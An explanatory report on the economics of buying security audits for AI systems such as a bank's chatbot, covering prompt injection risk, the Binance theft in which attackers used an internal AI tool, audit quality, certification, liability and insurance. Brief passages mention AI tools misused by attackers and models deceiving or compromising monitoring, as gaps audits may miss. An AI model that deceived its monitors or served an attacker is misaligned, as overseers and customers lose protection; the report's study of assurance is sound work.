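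Unreported attacks and incomplete accounts could make the risk look much smaller than it is. As a rough example, suppose 200 similar banks each have a 2% chance per year of a serious attack through an AI system, or four attacks a year on average. If half of the victims stay silent, and half of the published accounts leave out the part that AI played, a security chief who follows the news will hear of about one a year. The risk will look like 0.5% a year, a quarter of its true size. The bank's own history probably won't correct the mistake, because at 2% a year it has an 82% chance of going ten years without an attack.

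Existing security tools also make AI systems look protected, although most of these tools were not built to stop prompt injection. Three-quarters of the companies Pentera surveyed relied on general security products for devices, cloud systems and applications to protect their AI, and 55% said their AI systems had the same level of controls as the rest of their IT.

Relying on general tools is sometimes reasonable. The security leaders in ETR's survey considered data security and access control the most important protections for generative AI, and companies already buy products for both. But the bank can't use general tools to check whether it has set the right access limits for its chatbot.

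Pentera's survey also gives a reason to be careful with answers about controls. A third of the executives said their company had no technical controls for AI, but 75% said they used general tools for the purpose, so at least 8% must have chosen both answers.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools contributed to the theft. This incident should change what companies buy, if any single incident can.

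*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer and login details, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

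Accounts of AI's role changed within days. On 30 October, before Binance had explained the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a commentator's warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. On 2 November, *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that Binance's disclosures did not link the theft to AI. The incident report came out the next day and mentioned the internal tool.

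Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, then blamed employees who wrote software by giving instructions to an AI. The engineer infected in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool, but he clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The same trick would have worked on someone looking for software unrelated to AI, such as a spreadsheet program.

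Ori Segal, whose company Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, gave a narrower explanation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thought only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new. The attack also relied on a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, none of which required an AI model, he said.

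Segal's version fits the sequence of events best, and it makes the theft a weak argument for AI security audits. An audit might have helped if it had tested what the internal tool would do for an attacker logged in as an employee, but not if it had only checked the text a chatbot produces. Tighter permissions and a separate machine for running strangers' code could have stopped the attack without any AI-specific product.

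Segal also said that employees who suspect a job interview has infected their work laptop may not tell their employer, because they would have to admit to looking for another job. He stressed that he had no evidence that this had happened at Binance.

Binance responded by rebuilding systems and retiring credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Binance Prepares AI Security Research Fund for Blockchain Environments* (2026) that the company is also preparing a fund for research on AI security in blockchain systems.

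There is no evidence yet that other companies have changed what they buy. Five weeks after the theft, few will have had time to approve a new budget. Any later increase will also be hard to attribute to the Binance theft, because planned spending was already rising. Holmes's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reported in September that large companies had significantly raised planned spending on monitoring employees' use of AI and on AI models that find software vulnerabilities, neither of which is an audit of an AI system.

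In August, before the theft, Gartner forecast that spending on products that secure AI would be $4.8 billion in 2027, and this can serve as a rough baseline. Spending well above that would be a hint that the theft increased demand, though other incidents and new rules could also increase it.

### Which buyers still lack awareness

Lack of awareness is still a serious obstacle for organisations that deploy other companies' AI and have few specialists. The recruitment firms in CDEI's study are the clearest case. A firm that believes its supplier has checked everything has no reason to look for an auditor. Smaller organisations are probably in a similar position, but the 2026 surveys contain little direct evidence about them. Pentera's survey excluded companies with fewer than 3,000 employees, and ETR's included smaller firms but reported only combined results.

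Lack of awareness is also an obstacle among senior managers outside security, even at companies whose security chief understands the risk. CDEI found that many senior decision-makers had never heard of responsible AI and so did not fund work on it. Customer pressure is unlikely to make up for this. DSIT found that the public worried about a limited range of AI risks, so consumers' choices gave businesses no clear signal about which risks to reduce.

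Most security chiefs at large companies already know about the danger and are looking at products, so further general warnings about AI would add little. They lack a reliable list of their company's AI systems and people who know how to test those systems.

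## Can a buyer tell a good audit from a poor one?

Buyers usually can't tell from the report alone. When the bank's auditor finds no serious weakness, either the chatbot has none or the auditor didn't test it properly, and the report can look the same in both cases.

Suppose half of all chatbots like the bank's have a serious weakness, which a thorough auditor finds 90% of the time and a superficial auditor 20% of the time. After a clean report from a thorough auditor, the chance that the chatbot has the weakness is 9%. After a clean report from a superficial auditor, it is 44%, hardly better than the 50% the bank started with. If the bank is equally likely to have hired either kind, the chance after a clean report is 31%.

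Reported weaknesses are easier to judge, because the bank's engineers can repeat each attack and see whether it works. But they can't count the weaknesses the auditor missed, and a long list of trivial findings can make a weak test look thorough.

Experience doesn't help much either. Someone who buys a bad used car normally finds out within months. At the 2% yearly risk assumed earlier, the bank will probably go many years without a serious attack, whether its auditor was good or bad. When an attack does succeed, the cause may be something that changed after the audit. An audit is what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it.

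Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 AI assurance professionals and experts for two non-profits, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They conclude that companies have little evidence or guidance for judging an assurance provider. In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the British government also found that the quality of providers' services was unclear, according to a summary on Wired-Gov.

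### How hidden quality can drive out good auditors

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality affects trade. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers lower their offers further.

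The same could happen with audits. Suppose half of the auditors are thorough and half are superficial:

| | Thorough audit | Superficial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to provide | $70,000 | $10,000 |

A buyer who can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one will pay at most the average value, which is $60,000. Thorough auditors would lose $10,000 on every job at that price, so they leave the market. Once buyers realise that only superficial auditors remain, they won't pay more than $20,000, and competition may push the price down towards $10,000. Each thorough audit would have been worth $30,000 more than it cost, so buyers and thorough auditors both lose.

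Thorough auditors can stay in the market if the average audit is worth at least $70,000, which requires at least 62.5% of auditors to be thorough. Even if 65% are thorough, the average audit is worth only $72,000. At that price, a thorough auditor makes $2,000 per job and a superficial one makes $62,000. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to do superficial audits, and the share of thorough ones may soon drop below 62.5%.

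It is hard to know how far this has happened with AI security audits, because there is no agreed measure of quality to compare with prices. But several of the assumptions fail in practice, and some of those failures help thorough auditors.

The prospect of repeat business encourages an auditor to do thorough work only if the buyer is likely enough to notice poor work. Suppose a trusted auditor charges a bank $90,000 a year for thorough work and makes a profit of $20,000. If it secretly switched to superficial work, it would make a profit of $80,000 a year until the bank noticed and dropped it. If the auditor values next year's income at 90% of this year's, thorough work is more profitable only when the bank has more than a one-in-three chance each year of noticing the switch. A bank that relies on a breach to reveal poor work has only a 2% chance each year. The threshold would be lower if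 an auditor caught by one client also lost others, but clients seldom see each other's reports.

Buyers also differ in how much they know. A large bank with its own red team can read an auditor's test logs and recognise lazy work, while a recruitment firm that bought its chatbot ready-made probably can't.

Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, some audit buyers don't want quality. A company that only needs a document to show its customers may prefer the $20,000 audit even if it knows exactly how weak that audit is. The customers who rely on the document then bear the risk.

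Allegations about ordinary security audits show how a poor audit could pass for a good one. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security schemes. The whistleblower also said Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve called the accusations misleading and said they contained inaccurate claims, The American Bazaar reported.

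Some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve's documents when they vetted suppliers, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If the allegations are true, even buyers with their own security teams missed the problem. The accuser claimed to work for a former Delve client and to have investigated with others who had also found the service underwhelming. The accuser said Delve had misled hundreds of customers by then. Buyers can identify a bad supplier by its reputation, but that reputation may take a long time to form.

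### Why AI audits are especially hard to judge

Auditors have no agreed set of tests for AI systems. Groves and colleagues found broad agreement that assurance should check claims about AI systems, but no coherent list of the activities it includes. Some interviewees with finance backgrounds wanted to reserve the word "audit" for checks against a defined standard, while others used it as convenient shorthand. If the bank asks two firms for a price, both may offer "red teaming" when one means 300 automated prompts and the other means three weeks of work by specialists.

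Agreement on which tests to run wouldn't be enough for a buyer to tell a good audit from a poor one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, points out that red teaming depends on the tester's skill. Benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being any safer.

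Audit results also become outdated when the model or anything around it changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The bank controls its own instructions and tools, but its provider can change the model. If the provider changes it every three months, an annual audit describes the current system for at most a quarter of the year.

They propose a certificate that lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapses when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year and use software to monitor those that change quickly. An early tool called stampr-AI checks whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed, which could warn a buyer that a report no longer applies. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should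 trigger a new audit, and a rule that counted every small change would make certificates lapse constantly.

Auditors often can't see enough of the system. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers, while white-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. Most outside evaluators of leading models get only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. The bank can't give its auditor white-box access because it doesn't own the model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a downstream company fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses.

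An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. If the marketing department has a second chatbot that isn't on the list of systems to audit, a clean report on the first doesn't cover it. Companies also sometimes withhold information deliberately, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes in its summary of the British roadmap that they may err on the side of doing so when they lack clear guidance.

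Some of that caution is reasonable, since auditors could leak trade secrets or customer data. Secure testing environments could protect both sides by keeping each side's secrets hidden from the other. The non-profit OpenMined has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in live use.

### Who pays the auditor

A bank that hires an auditor for its own information wants to hear bad news, so paying the auditor does little harm. If the bank is well informed, the auditor can also win repeat business by doing honest work. The incentives are worse when the report is for somebody else, such as a customer, a regulator or an insurer that needs reliable audits to set its prices. An AI provider that wants a clean report to show customers has a reason to choose a lenient auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason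 to be lenient.

Groves and colleagues reserve the term "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess, and call a hired outsider a second party. They would therefore not call most of these audits third-party. The Singapore pilot's definition didn't rule out such a contract, so a buyer who sees "third-party audit" on a report should ask who paid for the audit.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Independence rules in other fields typically flag a client as a concern once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below that share because so few companies build leading models. Even if they charge nothing, they may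 also depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues urge progress towards such a system by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on which works best. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, offers a more modest safeguard. Its AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result, though an evaluator who follows both rules could still worry about losing the client.

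### Certificates that buyers can already ask for

Companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. To get certified, a company sets up processes for managing its AI, such as assessing risks and assigning clear responsibilities, and an outside certifier checks them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including the competence of their staff.

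Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed were unimpressed by ISO/IEC 42001, mainly because it can reduce to yes-or-no questions about whether a process exists, with no measure of how good it is. One auditor said that a company could comply with some criteria by doing very little or a great deal, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Even a better certifier would check against the same criteria, so a supplier can hold a valid certificate and still sell a chatbot that leaks account balances.

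A buyer can learn something from the certificate. A supplier with no named person responsible for AI risk probably won't retest its chatbot after an update, and certification should expose such a gap. But it can't replace testing the system by attacking it, and buyers may read too much into it. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools needed certification before they could be sold.

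More specific standards can still leave out important qualities. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and prescribes the measure to use, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. This makes audits easier to compare, but one interviewee pointed out that the measure ignores accuracy, so a tool that picks candidates at random could score well. Some interviewees defended imperfect standards as a way to get companies started. Others feared that such standards would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise and discredit the profession.

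Buyers can also look for auditors with personal qualifications. BABL AI and ForHumanity certify people who complete their training programmes, and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also runs training. Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, though many thought their own organisation should provide it.

Buyers who rely on a qualification to choose an auditor have to judge the certificate instead of the auditor. One interviewee said that some certificates reflect real ability and others "just look nice", and it is hard to know which. Another noted that many experts don't need a certificate. If those experts don't get certified, having a certificate could even become a sign of inexperience.

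A certificate separates good auditors from bad ones only if it is much harder for the bad ones to get. In the example above, a superficial auditor makes at most $10,000 on an audit that buyers recognise as superficial. If a certificate let it charge $100,000, it would make $90,000. The certificate would therefore have to cost a superficial auditor more than $80,000 per audit to deter it, but cost a thorough auditor less than $30,000. An exam costs both of them about the same. Inspections of finished audits come much closer to meeting these conditions, because a superficial auditor could pass them only by doing the thorough work.

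### Schemes still in development

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends several measures of this kind. Oversight bodies would regularly reassess auditors' competence, keep public registers, handle complaints and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. They would also require auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer it widely enough. A buyer could then check whether an auditor was on the register, or had been removed from it, without understanding red teaming. The value of these measures would depend on whether the oversight body actually removed auditors from the register.

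Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare the results. The new body could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Setting it up would probably require new laws.

Britain has started with voluntary measures. DSIT's September 2025 roadmap proposed a consortium to build a profession of AI assurers, and the consortium launched in June 2026. BCS, the British professional body for computing, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry group. The consortium's first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assurers need and a map of the information they need from clients. Professional certification would come later. When the roadmap came out,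 techUK explained that certification would probably begin with auditors because auditing is relatively mature.

In September 2026 the consortium was still working on all three tasks, according to techUK's *One year on*. British buyers therefore can't yet use the scheme to choose an auditor. The accountancy body ICAEW welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics. But the compliance software company ISMS.online notes that the government itself found few standards that accredited assurers could certify against. Inspectors need such standards to decide what counts as careless work under a code of ethics.

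*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), proposes a common method for assessing AI systems. It sets out who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, which questions to ask those people, how to score the answers and the system's results against good practice, and how to write the report. The team tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts.

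In early trials, the method worked in two very different organisations and found problems specific to each system. But its designers ran both trials, so the results can't show whether two unrelated auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same system. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. They don't claim to have shown that a better development process leads to a better system, and neither trial was a security audit of a chatbot.

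Readers of an audit also often don't know how deeply the auditor looked. To address this, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. Each level describes how much access an auditor had and what the auditor might have missed.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Possible now |
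| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, incident records and staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks of hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that no one has foreseen | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

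Only level 1, the lowest, had been tried when the proposal came out. In one early example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They admit that level 1 relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They also call their cost estimates very uncertain.

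The levels would stop a three-week test from passing as a full investigation, which is an improvement. But they describe access and effort more than skill, so an incompetent auditor could spend months inside a company and still miss the main problem. Without inspections, the reader must also trust the auditor's own account of which level it reached. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for buyers to want someone else to test the scheme, but not a reason to dismiss it.

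Also, the levels apply to developers of leading models, not to deployers such as the bank. Even an audit at the cheapest level would cost at least three times what a thorough audit was worth to the buyer in the earlier example. The bank would benefit mainly by reading the result of its provider's audit, if the provider had one and shared it.

### Testing the auditor

A buyer with some expertise can test an auditor without waiting for these schemes. The bank could make a copy of its chatbot, plant five weaknesses in it and give it to the auditor without saying where they are. If a thorough auditor finds each weakness 90% of the time, it has a 92% chance of finding at least four. A superficial auditor that finds each one 20% of the time has less than a 1% chance of doing so. If the bank ran this test every year, it would almost certainly catch an auditor that switched to superficial work, well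 above the one-in-three chance needed to make honest work pay.

The planted weaknesses have to be about as hard to find as real ones, or the test will overstate a poor auditor's skill. Finding one also must not make the others easier to find, because the calculation treats them as independent.

The bank can also ask for the full log of attacks, including the failed ones, and rerun a sample. A log with 300 near-identical prompts is easy to recognise. For an important system, the bank could sometimes pay a second auditor to repeat the work without seeing the first report. Doing this in half of all years, chosen at random, would add an average of $45,000 a year to a $90,000 audit.

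All of these checks need someone who understands how attacks on AI systems work, and Pentera's survey suggests that even many large companies are short of such people. A company without that expertise could hire a consultant to plant the weaknesses, but it would then have to judge the consultant.

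## When is an audit worth its price to the buyer?

An audit is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. But a company counts only its own losses, so if a leak would mostly hurt customers, the company may turn down an audit whose total benefit exceeds its price. Liability law can make the company pay for more of the harm. Insurance can strengthen the case for an audit if insurers give better terms to companies that test their systems, and can weaken it if they don't.

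### What an audit costs

Audit prices vary widely because audits involve very different amounts of work. At an assumed $250 an hour, a typical test in the Singapore pilot would cost $12,500 to $25,000, while even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues proposed for developers of leading models would cost at least $300,000. An assumed fee of $40,000 for the bank's chatbot would buy a smaller job than the $90,000 audit in the earlier example.

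Besides the audit fee, the bank has to pay for the time its staff spend collecting documents, giving the auditor access, answering questions and fixing any problems the auditor finds. One example is certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says this takes most organisations about four to eight weeks, including closing any gaps.

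Suppose the bank's audit takes half of two engineers' time for six weeks. At $4,000 a week per engineer, that costs $24,000. If the audit also delays a new version of the chatbot by three weeks, and that version would save the bank $10,000 a week, the delay costs another $30,000. The total cost of the $40,000 audit is then $94,000, and the department affected by the delay may not be the one that pays the auditor.

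### How much a company should spend on security

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, describes it with four quantities. The probability of a breach without further spending is *v*, and the cost of a breach to the company is *L*. The company spends *z* on protection, which lowers the probability of a breach to *S*(*z*, *v*). The expected loss is *vL* at the start, and the net benefit of spending *z* is

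[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that spending can bring the risk close to zero but never eliminate it. The company should keep spending until the next dollar would save only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of the function *S*, they showed that a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

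A simple case shows where that number comes from. Suppose spending reduces the probability exponentially, so that *S* = *v*e^(−*kz*), where a larger *k* means more effective protection. The company should stop when *kvL*e^(−*kz*) = 1, which gives *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is

*z*/*vL* = ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*.

The share reaches its maximum, 1/e, when *x* = e. The company spends less if protection is less effective than that, because it gets too little for its money, and also if protection is more effective, because a small sum removes most of the risk.

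Suppose the bank's chatbot has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $200,000, and the ceiling on everything the bank spends to protect the chatbot, including audits, repairs and blocking software, is about $74,000. In the exponential case, a bank that had reason to spend the full $74,000 would cut the risk from 10% to 3.7%.

Free testing tools are attractive because early spending removes the most risk. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of a manufacturer whose $100 million database has a 60% chance of being breached. Under the example's assumptions, the first million dollars of protection reduces the expected loss by $45 million, the second by about $8 million and the fourth by $1.4 million, while a fifth would save less than it cost.

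For the bank, running Garak could be the equivalent of that first million. Suppose an engineer spends a week with the free tool, at a cost of $4,000, and the resulting repairs halve the expected loss to $100,000. A $40,000 audit that halves the remaining risk is then worth $50,000, which is less than its full cost of $64,000 including the $24,000 of staff time. The bank could reasonably stop after the Garak scan. This works only if it has an engineer who can use the tool and interpret the results, and many companies don't have one. A scan by the bank's own staff also does little to reassure an outside customer who wants independent evidence.

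### Exceptions to the 37% rule

The ceiling depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet all the original conditions but in which the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson also found cases close to 100% after relaxing a technical condition on the smoothness of *S*. In these examples, a fixed sum removes all or nearly all of the threat, so it makes sense to keep spending until the threat is nearly gone.

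Other mathematicians have extended the 37% result to a wide range of functions, so it remains a useful rule of thumb. But Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume Gordon and Loeb's functions describe any real system. To find the right function for chatbots, someone would have to measure how much risk remains after different amounts of spending.

Not knowing the probability of a breach is an even bigger difficulty. If the audit and the repairs together halve the risk, the $40,000 fee pays for itself only when the chance of the $2 million loss is above 4%. At the 2% yearly risk assumed earlier, the audit would reduce expected losses by $20,000 in its first year, and at 10% it would reduce them by $100,000. The bank can't easily learn from experience which risk estimate is right, because at a yearly risk of 10% it still has a 35% chance of going ten years without a breach.

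Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic about estimating new risks. Red teaming a live AI system is cheap compared with stress-testing a nuclear power station, and even nuclear insurers estimated risk well with little data. They estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. But red teaming measures how often an attempted attack succeeds, and the bank also needs to know how often criminals will try and how much they will take.

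### Losses that fall on customers

Customers may bear part of the $2 million loss. If they bear three quarters of it, through stolen money they never recover and time spent dealing with fraud, the bank's expected loss falls to $50,000 and its spending ceiling to about $18,000. Willemson's 50% case would raise that ceiling only to $25,000.

The ceiling applies to spending that a company can adjust dollar by dollar, but an audit is a single purchase, so it helps to compare its cost and savings directly. An audit that halves the risk saves the bank $25,000 and costs $40,000. It saves the bank and its customers $100,000 in total. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added such outside losses to the model, and the best level of spending for society then depends on the total loss rather than the company's share.

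*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a market failure in which companies don't measure their own risks or price the harm to others. It proposes four market-based remedies: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks on companies. All four require comparable information about AI systems, so the paper recommends standard disclosures.

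They also point out that companies dislike uncertainty as well as loss. Their formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment is

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how much the return could vary and *λ* is the company's aversion to risk. This makes the audit somewhat more attractive to the bank. With a quarter of the loss at stake, halving the risk from 10% to 5% reduces *σ* by about $41,000. The audit would cover its fee if *λ* were at least 0.37, meaning that the bank would pay 37 cents to avoid each dollar of that variation. Investors' checks could have a similar effect by making risky companies pay more for capital.

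Tomei and colleagues cite the video-calling company Zoom as a success for auditing. When its use surged during the pandemic, critics questioned its security. Zoom hired outside firms to assess it, then improved its encryption. Zoom's reputation was at stake, so it had a private reason to pay. A recruitment firm doesn't have the same reason if its applicants never learn which chatbot leaked their data.

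Contracts can also shift losses from the deployer to the AI provider. According to Tomei and colleagues, some providers have offered to cover customers' losses without limit (an unlimited indemnity) to keep up sales. An audit is then worth less to the deployer and more to the provider.

### How liability returns the loss to the company

If customers can sue, the bank bears some of their losses, which can make the audit worth buying even if most victims are never fully compensated. In the example, the $40,000 audit pays for itself once the bank bears at least 40% of the total loss. It already bears 25%, so customers would need to recover only a fifth of their losses.

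Liability works less well against companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. Trout calls such companies "judgment-proof", because a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had compensated everyone. A start-up with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm its chatbot does. If it has a 10% risk of losing everything, its expected loss is $30,000, and an audit that halves the risk is worth only $15,000 to it.

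Having to prove negligence also weakens liability, because customers rarely know how a company tested its system. Trout favours liability without proof of fault for certain AI catastrophes and cites American workplace accidents as a precedent. After new laws in the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Technology also improved in those years, so insurers were responsible for only part of the decline.

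Audits can provide the evidence that courts need. *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024), from the US agency NTIA, lists liability among the systems that could use information from AI evaluations. But this could deter companies from buying audits, because a report listing a weakness that a bank never fixed would help a customer's lawyer. A cautious legal department might prefer that nobody write it.

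Lawmakers could reverse that incentive with a safe harbour, which protects companies from lawsuits if they pass an independent assessment. California's Senate Bill 813 proposed one for developers of AI models approved by independent panels. It would have given developers a strong reason to seek assessment, but if a panel missed a weakness, the victims would have borne the loss. That is a serious drawback because it is hard to tell a good audit from a poor one.

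### Partnership on AI's study of demand

Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, examines why organisations buy less independent assurance than its value would justify. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises the study for Armilla, a company that sells AI insurance and took part in the workshop behind it. The study identifies three sources of demand: commercial advantage, regulation and liability. All three are still too weak, for five reasons:

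- Many organisations, especially outside finance and healthcare, don't know what could go wrong with their AI, and they underestimate the damage to their reputation.
- Some that know the risks don't know that independent assurance exists.
- Rules differ between jurisdictions, so companies wait to see what they will have to do.
- Developers worry about showing outsiders their models and documents.
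- Developers already have their own testing teams.

Price isn't on Wahl's list, which is understandable because a company that sees no loss to prevent won't pay even a small fee. Lower prices wouldn't sway a recruitment firm that thinks its supplier has checked everything, though they would help companies such as the bank, which knows its risk but bears too little of it.

The study considers several ways to raise demand: mandatory assessments, government purchasing rules that favour assured systems, public registers of AI uses, incident reporting, safe harbours and insurance. According to the study, a complete exemption from liability would probably not divide risk fairly between developers and the public. The study also recommends better oversight of assurers, since demand should grow as their quality improves, and says policymakers may have to act directly to get assurers access to AI systems.

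Partnership on AI concludes that insurance "is not a ready-made lever to promote assurance uptake". In theory, insurers would charge less to companies that had passed an independent audit, more companies would then buy audits, and the results would help insurers set better prices. But insurers need reliable audits before they can start, and the market lacks them. Partnership on AI expects this cycle to develop partly by itself and asks insurers and policymakers to speed it up. It also warns that insurance mainly addresses legal liability, so insurance will do little about harm that nobody can sue over.

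People in the field seem to agree that insurance won't be enough. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports a poll from a workshop that Partnership on AI held in Glasgow with Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand and 41% chose registers and incident reporting, while insurance and safe harbours were less popular. Low demand was one of the biggest gaps, according to 52% of attendees. Most attendees were interested in assurance and some sell it, so the poll reflects what suppliers and researchers want rather than what would persuade a buyer.

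### Insurers that exclude AI

Until recently, many companies had insurance for AI losses without having asked for it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that general liability, professional and cyber policies paid for such losses because they did not exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Such cover reduces the value of an audit to the buyer. Suppose the bank is liable for the full $2 million but its policy pays everything above $100,000. The bank's expected loss is then $10,000, and an audit that halves the risk saves it only $5,000.

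| Who bears the $2 million loss | Bank's expected loss | Value to the bank of halving the risk | Does a $40,000 fee pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank bears all of it | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Customers bear three quarters | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Customers bear three quarters but recover half of that from the bank | $125,000 | $62,500 | Yes |
| The bank is liable for all of it, but an insurer pays all but $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |

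These figures leave out staff time, delays, and any change in the premium if the bank buys an audit.

American insurers have begun to end silent cover, where a policy covers AI losses only because it doesn't exclude them. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording (and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001), published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim to which that estimate contributed. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

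Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April. (CGL stands for commercial general liability.) The title overstates the evidence, because the 2,369 records are regulatory filings, and an insurer with a filing in force can add the exclusion to many policies or to none. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A lawyer interviewed by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expected the filings to lead to actual exclusions soon but said it was too early to know how broad they would be.

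For the bank, an insurance exclusion that applied to its chatbot would raise the value of the audit from $5,000 to $100,000. But the standard exclusion is written for general liability policies, and a leak of account data would more likely lead to a claim on a cyber or professional policy. So the number of filings probably overstates how much exclusions raise demand for security audits.

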